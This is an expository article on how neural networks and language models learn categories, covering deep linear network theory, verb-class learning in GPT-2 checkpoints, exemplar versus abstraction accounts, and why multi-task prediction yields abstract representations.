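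Even for ordinary gradient descent, the exact solution assumes that modes don't interact at the start. Small random weights approximately satisfy this assumption, but large ones may not. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, includes a case in which learning fails to proceed mode by mode even though the modes start separate, and leaves open whether it always does so when they interact. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect broad categories early in training, but whether language models learn them then is an empirical question.

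### Finding a category in noise

The properties in the four-item table are perfectly reliable. Suppose instead that a table has N items and N′ properties, and a category consists of K of the items and K′ of the properties. Within the category, each property is present with probability p, and everywhere else in the table with a lower probability q. Saxe and colleagues measure how far one such property stands out by the signal-to-noise ratio

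SNR = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

They define the *category coherence* as

C = SNR × K K′ / √(N N′)

The network learns the category only if C is greater than 1, and learns it better as C increases. This result comes from random matrix theory, so it is exact only in the limit of very large tables with a fixed ratio of items to properties.

Saxe and colleagues tested it on a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties containing three categories, with no pattern visible in the raw table. After training, the network had three modes with large singular values, each with large numbers for one subset of items and one subset of properties. Sorting the rows and columns by these numbers revealed the three categories as blocks. When the researchers varied the category size and the signal-to-noise ratio, recovery depended on these quantities only through C, as the theory predicts.

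Single properties are not enough to identify a category. In a table of this size, with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, each property of a category with 40 items and 40 properties is present in 112 items on average. An unrelated property is present in about 100, give or take 9 or 10 by chance, so a count of 112 does not stand out among 1,600 properties. Pairs of properties are little better. Two of the category's properties occur together in 16 items on average and two unrelated ones in 10, but about 60,000 unrelated pairs reach 16 by chance, and the category has only 780 pairs.

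The category's pairs all involve the same 40 items, whereas the chance pairs are scattered over different ones. Someone who knew the 40 properties could easily find the members, because members have 16 of them on average and other items have 4. Someone who knew the members could find the properties in the same way. Psychologists had objected that definitions of a coherent category are circular, because identifying the members seems to require knowing the properties, and vice versa.

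Gradient descent builds up both lists together. Early in training, an item's weights change according to the properties it has, and properties that already have larger weights count for more. A property's weights change in the same way according to the items that have it. If the random starting weights happen to lean slightly towards the category's members, the properties common to those members gain weight. This in turn increases the members' weights, including those of members the starting weights didn't favour. The lucky pairs also reinforce themselves, but each involves few cells of the table. Below the threshold, accidental patterns in the noise are the strongest modes, so the network learns those instead.

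In this example the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 and C is 1,600/1,265 = 1.26, just above the threshold. Saxe and colleagues write that a category of this size "can be easily learned", which is too generous at this noise level. The supplement gives the squared overlap between the learned property pattern and the true one as

1 − (r + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + 1))

where r = N/N′ and θ² = C√r. Here r is 0.625 and θ² is 1, so the squared overlap is 0.19 and the overlap itself is 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is none. Raising p to 0.7 makes C 5.1 and the overlap 0.88. So the network detects a category of this size at the lower value of p, but the pattern it learns is mostly noise.

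Having many properties can make up for each one being weak. With 40 members and p = 0.4, C exceeds 1 once the category has at least 32 properties. More data also helps if the category grows with the table. Doubling the numbers of items, properties, members and category properties together doubles C, but adding only items or properties outside the category lowers it.

The theory also assumes that the noise in each cell is independent of the noise in the others. The batch of bleggs that stayed too long in the kiln violates this assumption. It links a set of items to a set of properties, as a category does, so it has its own mode. The mathematics is the same for a manufacturing accident as for a natural kind. The network learns whichever patterns are strong, and someone has to find out afterwards what each one corresponds to.

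Changing the properties of some items can also change which patterns are strong. Saxe and colleagues add a property, bright colour, to the original table, and only the canary and the rose have it. The mode that separates animals from plants stays the same, but the two finer modes now separate bright items from dull ones, and the canary and oak from the salmon and rose. The salmon has the same properties as before, yet the network now groups it differently. This example is unusually sensitive because the original two finer modes were equally strong. When singular values are equal or close, the data determine the space the modes span together but may not determine their individual directions, so a small change in the data can rotate them. Researchers who look for category directions in a trained network can face the same ambiguity.

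### When the cues are the input

A network that recognizes bleggs receives the colour and shape of the egg, not an identity code. With identity codes, a linear network can store any table, because every item has its own weights. It could even record the metal in the sea-blue spheroids, which a linear network could not compute from colour and shape.

Second, a network that uses identity codes can't respond to an object it wasn't trained on, because that object's input unit has no trained weights. Saxe and colleagues therefore train the network on one fact about the new item, such as "a blick can move", and change only the weights from its input unit. In the fully trained four-item network, the outputs for the blick are then 0.79 for growing, 0.5 each for flying and swimming, and −0.21 for having roots, which are reasonable guesses about an unknown animal. A network with cues as inputs doesn't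 need this extra step, because a new object is a new combination of familiar cues.

Cues as inputs bring their own correlations, which the identity codes had removed. In the simplest case, each mode involves one direction of variation in the input, with variance δ. The growth equation becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − δa)

The mode now levels off at s/δ instead of s. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* uses a solution of this form, in which input correlations affect the level a mode reaches but not how fast it grows for a given s. Saxe and colleagues found that such correlations can speed up or slow down learning. Both results can hold because s measures how the inputs vary with the outputs. If the true relation between them stays the same, a direction with more variance has a larger s, and the network learns it sooner.

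In the blegg example, a linear network with a hidden layer receives five cues and no category labels, and is trained to reproduce the cues at its output. Each cue is coded +1 for the blegg-like value and −1 for the rube-like one. It matches the object's category 80% of the time and is independent of the other cues within a category. Across all objects, any two cues have a correlation of 0.36. The strongest mode gives all five cues equal weight and has a singular value of 1 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.44, while the other four modes have 0.64. The network therefore learns the equal-weight mode 3.8 times as fast as the others.

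The equal-weight sum of these cues is proportional to the log-odds of "blegg". A network with only one hidden unit keeps this mode and loses the others, so the unit learns to compute what the central unit in Yudkowsky's second network computes, even though nobody labelled the bleggs. The match is only approximate when the cues differ in reliability.

Now suppose the network also has to reproduce ten measurements of the light in the factory. They are unrelated to the category, but one lamp affects them all, so any two have a correlation of 0.36. Their shared mode has a singular value of 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24, and a network with one hidden unit would represent the lamp. If the network had to predict the metal and the glow instead, none of the modes would represent the lamp, because the lamp carries no information about either. So the outputs a network has to predict partly determine which categories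 it finds.

The contrast between networks with and without a hidden layer is also weaker when a network learns to reproduce its own inputs. In that case s equals δ, and a network without a hidden layer follows τ db/dt = s(1 − b). It too learns strong modes sooner, although along exponential curves rather than S-shaped ones. So learning broad distinctions before narrow ones is not by itself evidence that a network learned in the way Saxe and colleagues describe.

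Other work takes the structure of the inputs into account. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives exact solutions for deep linear networks whose inputs already contain some class structure. In *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, Jain, Lake and Gureckis adapt that model to take raw pixels as input. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) defends linear networks as simplified models that still show many typical behaviours of deep learning. Saxe and colleagues list things their linear network can't do, including computations that depend on context and working out cause and effect.

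## Whether language models learn the category before its members

Linguists disagree about whether children learn classes of words before they learn how individual words behave. On the *abstraction-first* account, a learner first picks up how a whole class, such as verbs of giving, behaves, and only later how "sell" differs from "grant". Its defenders cite young children who understand sentences containing invented verbs. On the *exemplar-first* account, the learner stores the instances it has met and gradually forms the class from their similarities. Its defenders cite young children who use a verb only with the nouns and structures they have heard it with. The same question arises for language models, which researchers can test at different stages of training by saving copies of the network, called *checkpoints*.

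### Verb classes in GPT-2

*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) followed GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, through 450 checkpoints over 400,000 training steps. It compared 35 dative verbs (give, sell) with 36 motion verbs (go, walk). Both kinds can come before "to the", but the noun that follows is a recipient, such as "family", after a dative verb and a place, such as "airport", after a motion verb. A second pair of classes, with 16 verbs each, comes before "with the". Reciprocal verbs (speak, meet) are followed by a partner and "spray-load" verbs (spray, smear) by a substance. Since the preposition is the same within each pair, the model has to use the verb to predict the right kind of noun.

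For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's next-word probabilities over natural sentences cut off just before the noun. They compared these averages using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no words in common. They measured item learning by the average divergence between a verb and the others in its class. They measured class learning by counting the verbs that diverged more from the other class than from their own, according to a rank test.

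Dative and motion verbs separated into classes 50 steps before the verbs within either class began to diverge. In the other pair of classes, both changes began at the same time. The divergence between classes peaked at step 3,000 for the first pair and step 1,000 for the second, but verbs in the same class continued to diverge until the end of training.

Other distinctions appeared for whole classes at once. Before step 100, the model learned which verbs need an object. It learned the verb classes after step 100 and relative clauses after step 1,000. In "the person that they sold the land to", for example, it has to learn not to expect another noun after "to". It learned this at around step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for dative verbs. Three runs with different random starting weights gave the same overall order, though Jian and Manning acknowledge that the frequency of each construction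 could explain this order.

The order within a class could also have come from the text rather than from the model. To check this, Jian and Manning built an exemplar-first baseline that counts which words occur with each verb and adds 0.5 to every count. As the baseline processed more text, the dative verbs first diverged from one another and later converged. The two classes were further apart than the verbs within them only after the verbs converged. They conclude that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction that the baseline lacks.

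### Why a class average settles first

Any learner that pools evidence across verbs can be expected to learn about a class before its individual verbs, because it has more data on the class. Suppose it is estimating how often "to the" leads to a person after each of the 35 dative verbs. The average rate is 0.7, and the verbs' true rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. After four sentences with a verb, the estimate for that verb has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/4) = 0.23, more than twice the real variation between verbs. By then the learner has seen 140 sentences across all 35 verbs, so the class average has a standard error of only 0.04. If motion verbs average 0.3, the difference between the classes is about seven times its standard error. Measuring a single verb's rate with a standard error of 0.05 would take 84 sentences with that verb.

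The best estimate for one verb therefore combines its own record with the class average. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, gives a formula that puts this weight on the verb's own record:

n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of sentences with the verb, σ² is the variance of a single observation (0.21 in the example), and τ² is the variance between verbs (0.01). After four sentences the weight is 0.16, so a verb followed by a person all four times gets an estimate of 0.75, not 1. The weight reaches 0.5 after 21 sentences and 0.8 after 84.

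Kapatsinski further trained GPT-2 on an artificial language to see whether it pools in this way. Each string had a context word, then X or Y, then A or B. The first two words both affected the odds of A. After one pass through the data, the model treated all contexts ending in X alike, and by the twentieth it had separated them. Its predictions for rare contexts leaned more towards the group average. They were closest to the true probabilities after eleven passes, when the pooling resembled that of a standard statistical model designed to pool. This task is easier than learning verb classes, though, because the group label, X or Y, is part of the input.

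### A memorizer that gives the same order

A learner that doesn't pool observations across verbs can also appear to learn the class first. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) simulates two classes of 35 and 36 verbs. Its learners have no representation of a class and estimate each verb's next-word distribution from observations of that verb alone.

The first learner moves smoothly from a uniform distribution to the verb's true one:

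estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × true distribution

where α rises from 0 to 1. In 5,400 runs, the class difference appeared first 85% of the time and item differences 12% of the time.

A vocabulary of four nouns is enough to see how this happens. Let the true distributions be:

| | public | family | airport | scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| sell | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
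| go | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

At α = 0.1, the divergence is 0.0004 between "give" and "sell" and 0.0020 between "give" and "go". Both are tiny, but with dozens of verbs in each class, a rank test will detect that divergences are consistently larger between classes than within them. Houghton and Kapatsinski count item learning as started only when the average divergence within classes exceeds 0.01, and the divergence between "give" and "sell" doesn't reach that level until α = 0.58. Divergences within and between classes began to grow at the same moment, but they seem to start at different times because one test compares them with each other and the other compares them with a fixed threshold.

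The second learner counts words, as Jian and Manning's baseline does, and adds a constant k to every count. When k is small, the first few words make each verb look unique. When k is large, single observations barely change the estimate. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the results were:

| k | Class first | Items first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

The remaining runs were ties or failed to show one of the differences. When some verbs were much more common than others, as in real text, the order reversed only at a k of about 3 to 5. Jian and Manning's baseline used k = 0.5, but the vocabulary and amount of data also affect the result, so this table doesn't apply directly to their baseline.

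So the order in which the differences appear can't show that GPT-2 learns abstractions first. Jian and Manning's inference requires that a learner that only stores instances would show item differences first, but here such a learner often doesn't. Houghton and Kapatsinski accept that GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first. They also doubt that a network's knowledge of a category can be separated from its knowledge of the members, because part of what distinguishes "give" from "go" is what "give" shares with "sell".

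Their memorizers also leave out part of the exemplar account, in which similar instances support one another. In these simulations, instances have no effect on one another. The memorizers are closer to Saxe and colleagues' linear network without a hidden layer, in which each item has its own weights. GPT-2 uses the same weights for every verb, so learning about one verb can change its predictions for another.

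### A grammar with known levels

An artificial language can test for this kind of transfer, because the experimenter knows exactly which combinations the model has seen. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses strings made of one word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. Each category has 40 words. N, P and Q each divide into two subcategories of 20, and each subcategory of P and Q divides again into two groups of ten. A word from one group of P can come only before a word from the matching group of Q. An extra word at the beginning or end of each string stops the model from relying on position alone.

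The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with four numbers per word vector. At step 24,000, its word vectors had separated P from Q, with no visible structure inside either. The subcategories of 20 appeared by step 69,000 and the groups of ten by step 134,000. A hundred more models showed the same order in their predictions, as did models trained on six different arrangements of the categories.

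The early errors are more informative than the order. At step 15,000, given a string up to a word from the first group of P, the model assigned its 40 highest probabilities to the 40 words of Q. It ranked some Q words from the wrong groups above some from the right group, although the wrong-group words had never followed such a string in training. Words from N and P had never followed one either, but the model ranked them all below the Q words. A model that had only memorized its training strings would have no basis for ranking one unseen continuation above another. This model must have learned from other strings that Q words follow P words.

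This result, however, concerns only broad and narrow categories. It doesn't show that the model learns a class before its individual members, because the ten words in each smallest group are interchangeable. A network with four numbers per word also has little room to store separate profiles for 170 words, so its size may have favoured broad categories.

### Measuring the geometry during training

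Most evidence about when larger models acquire categories comes from probes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes on the output weights of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Of 35 word categories, 19 first became readable at step 256 and the rest between steps 128 and 1,000. These steps are also early in training, but they don't show when the model learned the differences between words in a category. A rise in probe accuracy doesn't show what training is changing at that moment, either.

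Another approach is to compare the activations with one another directly. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers to assign descriptions such as "dark red, small circle" to one of eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. The labels don't indicate that a red circle and a red square are related, but early in training, the activations for two descriptions were more similar if the descriptions shared a colour or shape. With enough capacity and training, the activations for the eight labels later moved towards being equally far apart. Some of the early similarity may come from descriptions that contain the same word. Still, a network can form a broad grouping early and later lose much of it, so we can't infer the order of learning from the finished model's geometry.

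Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how strongly training acts on a category. They used a probe to find the category's directions in the activations. They then calculated how sensitive the next-word error is to small changes in the activations, and what share of that sensitivity lay along those directions. Their measure, *Concept Energy*, compares that share with the share that random directions would capture, then subtracts the corresponding value for a probe trained on arbitrary word labels. It is positive when the error is especially sensitive to the category's own directions.

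One study tracked 12 properties through 19 checkpoints of two models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest gain in probe performance for 11 properties in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This lead depends on which point of the Concept Energy curve is used. Using the highest peak instead of the first lowers the counts to eight and seven, and using the point at which half of the total Concept Energy has accumulated lowers them to four in each model. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so a category may not have a single learning date.

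In the larger model, Concept Energy for word frequency and the probability of word pairs began to rise at step 16. For grammatical and semantic categories, it mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. So the model seems to learn some facts about particular words before the categories, though a word's frequency is weak evidence of how its use differs from that of other words in its class. For subject–verb agreement in the smaller model, Concept Energy peaked at about step 360, but the model's grammatical choices improved fastest at about step 1,400. Dates based on a model's output, such as Jian and Manning's, may therefore be too late. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues caution that their measure doesn't show whether the model uses a category.

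### Observations that would separate the accounts

It would be useful to compare each difference with its own final value. In the four-noun example, at α = 0.5 the divergence between "give" and "sell" is 31% of its final value and that between "give" and "go" is 24%. By this measure, the memorizer doesn't learn individual verbs later than classes. In a linear network with a hidden layer, the broad distinction reaches half its final strength before the finer ones do. Jian and Manning found that verbs in a class kept diverging long after the difference between classes had peaked. This fits the linear network better than the memorizer, but it isn't decisive, because rare verbs would also take longer to learn.

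A more direct test would train two models on text with identical sentences for "grant", but in one model's text the other dative verbs would be followed by places instead of recipients. Models that only memorize would predict the same nouns after "grant", whereas models that pool evidence across verbs would predict different ones, and the difference should be largest while "grant" is still rare. The errors in the synthetic grammar and the pooling in Kapatsinski's experiment are already evidence of this kind, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain how those models behave.

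Such transfer would not rule out an exemplar learner, which predicts from similar stored instances. Researchers could test for one by training a model without the few dative verbs most similar to "grant", and another without equally common but less similar dative verbs. If the model relies on stored instances of similar verbs, the first removal should change its predictions for "grant" much more. If it relies on a summary of the class, the two removals should have similar effects, provided the class average stays the same. A result in between would support Houghton and Kapatsinski's doubt that the two accounts describe different things in a network.

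## Why predicting many things makes a representation abstract

A network that has learned to tell bleggs from rubes may represent the difference differently under a white lamp than under a blue one. Its representation is *abstract* if the network codes the difference the same way under both lamps, so that a readout learned under one works under the other.

### Four stimuli and a readout

Two binary variables, category and lamp, give four stimuli. Here are two ways a network could represent them:

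| | Square | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|
| Blegg, white lamp | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Rube, white lamp | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Blegg, blue lamp | (1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Rube, blue lamp | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) |

In both, the first number codes the category and the second codes the lamp. The tetrahedron's third number codes their combination. It is 1 for a blegg under the white lamp or a rube under the blue one, and −1 for the other two pairings.

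In the square, the two white-lamp stimuli differ only in the first number, so a readout trained on them uses that number and also classifies the blue-lamp stimuli correctly. In the tetrahedron, they differ equally in the first and third numbers, so the readout adds the two. The sum is 2 for the blegg and −2 for the rube under the white lamp, but 0 for both under the blue lamp, so the readout can't tell them apart there. A probe trained on all four stimuli would separate the categories perfectly in either case, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether the representation is abstract.

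The tetrahedron's advantage is that a linear readout can divide its four points into two pairs in all three possible ways, whereas the square allows only two. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes a proposal by Bernardi and colleagues that neural representations combine the two properties, supporting many such divisions (a high *shattering dimensionality*) while keeping abstract categories in a few dimensions.

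The *parallelism score* measures abstractness as an angle. It is the cosine of the angle between the step from rube to blegg under one lamp and the same step under the other, which is 1 for the square and 0 for the tetrahedron. *Cross-condition generalization performance* is the accuracy of a readout in a condition it wasn't trained on. *How are linear representations learned?* connects the two measures with an approximate formula for the readout's error rate:

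error ≈ Φ(−αd/2)

Here α is the parallelism score, d is the distance between the categories in the new condition divided by the standard deviation of the noise along the readout, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 4, the error is 2.3% when α = 1, 16% when α = 0.5 and 50% when α = 0.

The formula assumes that someone resets the readout's threshold for the new condition. Suppose the blue lamp makes everything look more like a blegg, adding 1.5 to the first number in the square. The four points still form a parallelogram with a score of 1, but the rube under the blue lamp is now at 0.5, so a threshold of 0 classifies it as a blegg. Both the angle and the accuracy are therefore worth measuring.

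Some researchers use stricter measures that apply to single units. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) measures *disentanglement*, whether each unit predicts only one property, and *completeness*, whether only one unit predicts each property. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both category and lamp. This sharply lowers both scores, but a linear readout works as well as before.

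### What a single label does

Training on one category label pulls the members of each category together and pushes the categories apart. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) use information theory to explain this in *Category learning in deep neural networks*. They show that to minimize the standard classification error, the output layer has to estimate the probability of each category from the activations it receives, and the earlier layers have to make those activations as informative as possible about the category. This objective rewards information about the lamp only if the lamp helps to identify the category.

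The same analysis predicts that the network should be most sensitive to small changes in its input near a category boundary. A slightly different shade of blue changes the probability of "blegg" a lot there, but barely changes it well inside a category. The *Fisher information* measures how sharply the probabilities change with blueness. If the log-odds rise at a constant rate with blueness, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "blegg". This product is 0.25 at the boundary, where p = 0.5, and 0.0099 where p = 0.99, a ratio of about 25. Fisher information scales with squared distance, so if the network's sensitivity matches it, two shades that differ by the same small amount should be about five times as far apart in the activations at the boundary as at p = 0.99.

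Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found the predicted match in networks trained on artificial categories and on handwritten digits. They also found that the peak sensitivity can lie slightly to one side of the boundary when one category is more variable than the other. Their theory assumes that the network has adapted to the whole distribution of inputs, so it doesn't cover what a network learns from a small sample.

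### What many labels do

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, varied the number of labels a network learned to predict. Each stimulus had five continuous properties, drawn from normal distributions. A first network scrambled these into a code with an effective dimension of about 190, in which only about 4% of units were active for any given stimulus. Readouts trained on this code for one half of the stimuli did poorly on the other half. A second network received the scrambled code and learned a number of yes-or-no tasks. In each task, it had to determine whether a random weighted sum of the five properties was positive.

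The activations in the last hidden layer collapsed onto a line when the network learned one task and spread over a plane when it learned two. To measure abstractness, Johnston and Fusi trained a classifier for a new task on half the range of stimuli and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy passed 90% once the network had learned eight tasks. In a stricter test, a linear readout had to recover the value of a property, not just its sign, and it explained over 80% of the variance after nine tasks. After ten tasks, a classifier trained on the network's hidden layer needed nearly as few examples to learn a new task as one trained on the five properties themselves.

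These numbers make sense because the answers to all ten tasks depend on the same five properties. The answers therefore vary together in about five dimensions, and training strengthens a part of the hidden activity that also has about five. The answers also carry some information about the size of each property. A property that is large compared with the others determines the answer to nearly every task in which it has much weight, but when it is close to zero, those answers depend on the other properties.

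The result held under less idealized conditions. When each task applied to only part of the range of stimuli, the network needed 14 tasks to pass both tests. When each training example included the answer to only one task, it needed 11 tasks to pass the first test and 14 to pass the second. Reinforcement learning, which gives the network rewards instead of correct answers, worked with about ten tasks. When the inputs were images of chairs and simple shapes, first processed by an object-recognition network, the classifier generalized well and the readout of values generalized moderately well.

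### Why the abstract solution is the cheapest

Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026) prove a result of this kind in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*. Their network has one hidden layer of *ReLU* units, which output their total input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. It learns to give each stimulus several binary labels by minimizing the squared error plus a small penalty on the squares of all weights and biases. The labels are the variables themselves, not random mixtures of them as in the earlier experiment.

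The theorem's main assumptions are that every combination of labels is equally common, the network has at least two hidden units per label, and the inputs are *whitened*, so that any two stimuli are orthogonal. Under these assumptions, the hidden layer has a parallelism score of 1 at every global minimum of the objective. The result also holds for inputs that are more closely aligned with the labels than whitened ones.

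The proof first eliminates the weights. If we know how strongly each hidden unit responds to every stimulus, we can calculate the best output weights and the smallest input weights that produce those responses. The objective then depends only on the units' response patterns and on how much of each pattern the layer contains.

Wang and colleagues next allow any mixture of patterns, even one that would take infinitely many units. This makes the problem convex, so any mixture that satisfies the conditions for an optimum is a global minimum. For each pattern in use, the penalty on its input weights must equal its contribution to reducing the error, and no unused pattern may have a contribution larger than its penalty. With ReLU units, an optimal mixture can use only two patterns per label. In one, a unit responds equally to every stimulus that has the label and not at all to the rest, and the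 other is the reverse. A finite network can contain these patterns, so the solution also holds for the original problem.

In the lamp example, the four kinds of unit respond to bleggs, rubes, white light and blue light. Replacing a blegg with a rube turns one unit off and another on, whichever lamp is lit. The network could also solve the task with one unit for each combination, such as "blegg under the white lamp", which would give the tetrahedron. The penalty on the weights favours the first solution. When the penalty is small, a unit's cost is proportional to the size of its incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weights. With whitened inputs of length 1 and one stimulus for each combination, the total costs are:

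| Number of labels | Two units per label | One unit per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 31.0 |

The abstract solution uses 13% fewer resources with two labels and 47% fewer with four. Each added label doubles the number of combinations but adds only two label units.

The theorem describes the best possible network, which training may not find, though gradient descent did reach a score close to 1 in simulations. For deep networks, Wang and colleagues prove only that the abstract solution is a local minimum. Other response functions, including the S-shaped tanh, lead to the same geometry in very wide networks, but with tanh each unit usually mixes several labels. A search for a "blegg unit" could therefore fail even if the network's representation is perfectly abstract.

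The representation also becomes abstract only for properties that affect the labels. In the optimal solution, all stimuli with the same labels have identical hidden activations, so the hidden layer does not distinguish stimuli that differ only in other properties. Johnston and Fusi similarly predict that an animal trained on tasks involving three of five properties will form abstract representations of only those three.

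*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) proves a related result for networks whose hidden units compete in groups, with only the strongest unit in each group staying active. If such a network learns enough sufficiently different tasks, it recovers the categories behind its inputs, though not the names or order of the groups. The tasks supply class probabilities, and the paper leaves open whether a network would also recover the categories by predicting its own inputs.

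### Predicting the next token

Language models mostly learn by predicting the next token, not a separate list of labels. But the next token depends on many facts at once, so predicting it may have a similar effect. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sequences produced by five hidden processes, called factors. At each step, every factor emits a symbol, and the five symbols together determine which of 432 tokens appears. The tokens are numbered arbitrarily, so a token's number doesn't show which symbols it stands for.

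Predicting each of the five factors as well as possible requires two numbers that summarize its past. A network that keeps the factors separate therefore needs 10 dimensions, while one that represents all their joint states needs 242. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. A network with 480 dimensions, enough for the full joint representation, gave similar results. The directions for different factors were nearly perpendicular, so a linear readout for one factor should work whatever states the others are in.

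Keeping the factors separate loses no information if they are conditionally independent given the tokens so far. They can still be correlated. In a second experiment, each factor depended on the outputs of the factors before it, and the transformer again learned to represent the factors separately.

The researchers then broke conditional independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. The input doesn't mark which tokens are random, so a token that looks implausible for one factor is weaker evidence about the other four. Ten dimensions can no longer hold all the useful information. The activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level. They stayed near ten with 20% noise, but later expanded at higher levels.

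Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward separate factors. Saxe and colleagues' theory suggests another possible explanation. If the links between factors matter less for prediction than the factors do, a network would learn the links later simply because they are weaker modes. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need data in which the links were at least as strong as the factors.

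### Tasks that depend on combinations

The argument for abstraction fails if the tasks don't depend on the variables in a simple way. Johnston and Fusi divided the range of stimuli into a grid and randomly labelled each cell "yes" or "no". Networks trained only on these grid tasks didn't form abstract representations of the five properties, because the tasks have little in common with one another. But adding more than 45 grid tasks to 15 ordinary ones reduced abstraction only moderately. The ordinary tasks all reinforce the same few dimensions, while each grid task adds a small, separate component.

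*How are linear representations learned?* gives a formula for this effect in a linear network with one hidden layer. Let ν be the strength of the combination component (the tetrahedron's third number) divided by the strength of the category component, with νₓ for the inputs and ν_y for the targets the network has to predict. The parallelism score at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

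With tetrahedral inputs, νₓ = 1. If the targets contain no combination component, α is 1. If the combination component is a quarter as strong as the category component, α falls to 0.33. This could matter for language models because the next token often depends on combinations of facts.

ReLU networks can score below 1 even when the targets are perfectly clean. In a very wide network with category and lamp equally strong, the theory gives a score of 1 only if νₓ is at most 1. When the combination component of the input is 2.7 times as strong as the category component, the score before the ReLU is about 0.2, while a linear network would still reach 1. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' assumption that the inputs must vary at least as much along the label directions as along others.

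Applying the ReLU can't make a positive score higher and usually lowers it. A related effect appears in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model. Removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the measured activations raised the parallelism score for all 18 translation relations, such as English to Spanish. Probes generalized at least as well for 17 of them, but average accuracy improved by only about one percentage point.

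Learning more tasks can also make a representation harder to extend later. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 cities. Models trained on several tasks formed similar maps even when they shared no tasks. But when Park trained the models further to add new cities, some of the tasks interfered with placing those cities on the existing map.

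### When learning barely changes the hidden layer

All these results assume that training substantially reshapes the hidden layer. In a network with many more units than stimuli, or with large starting weights, small changes to many weights can be enough to fit the answers. The starting weights then have a lasting effect.

In the linear theory of *How are linear representations learned?*, the size of the starting weights affects how the parallelism score changes during training but not its final value. When the category component is stronger overall than the combination component, a network with very small starting weights learns the category first. Its score rises close to 1, stays there for a long time, then falls to its final value as the network learns the combination. With very large starting weights, the score never rises noticeably above its final value. In small image networks trained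 on coloured shapes, larger starting weights also led to lower peak scores. A researcher who measures a network with very small starting weights halfway through training could therefore overestimate how abstract its final representation will be.

Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and Latham (2023), in *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, study a one-hidden-layer circuit whose weights change very little as it learns to sort, for example, 20 unrelated stimuli into categories A and B. Each stimulus keeps most of its original activity pattern, but training shifts all the patterns along one shared direction, by an amount that depends on the category. This direction roughly follows the readout's starting weights, so the units that had strong connections to the readout before training become the most selective.

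The two categories can move in opposite directions or in the same one. If A moves by +1 and B by −1, units that respond more to A respond less to B, and the categories' activity patterns become negatively correlated. If A moves by +3 and B by +1, the patterns become positively correlated, but the gap between the categories is still 2, so two categories with similar average activity can still be easy to tell apart. In the model, high thresholds and steep response functions make positive correlation more likely. More stimuli make negative correlation more likely, as does faster learning in the readout than in the hidden layer. This could explain why experiments on monkeys found positive correlations between categories in the lateral intraparietal cortex and negative ones in the prefrontal cortex.

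Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues also trained the circuit on a task in which a context cue reversed the categories, so the right answer depended on the combination of stimulus and context. The activations then formed four clouds, one for each pairing of category and context. Category and context both became easier to read from single units, but that alone doesn't show that a category readout learned in one context would work in the other.

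### When the variables are correlated

Wang and colleagues' theorem requires every combination of labels to be equally common, but real variables are often correlated. Suppose the factory lights the white lamp for 95% of bleggs and the blue lamp for 95% of rubes. If category and lamp are coded as +1 and −1, their correlation is 0.9. A linear network with a hidden layer, trained to reproduce both variables from both, learns their sum and their difference as separate modes. The sum mode initially grows at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.9 and the difference mode at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.9, so the network learns the sum 19 times as fast.

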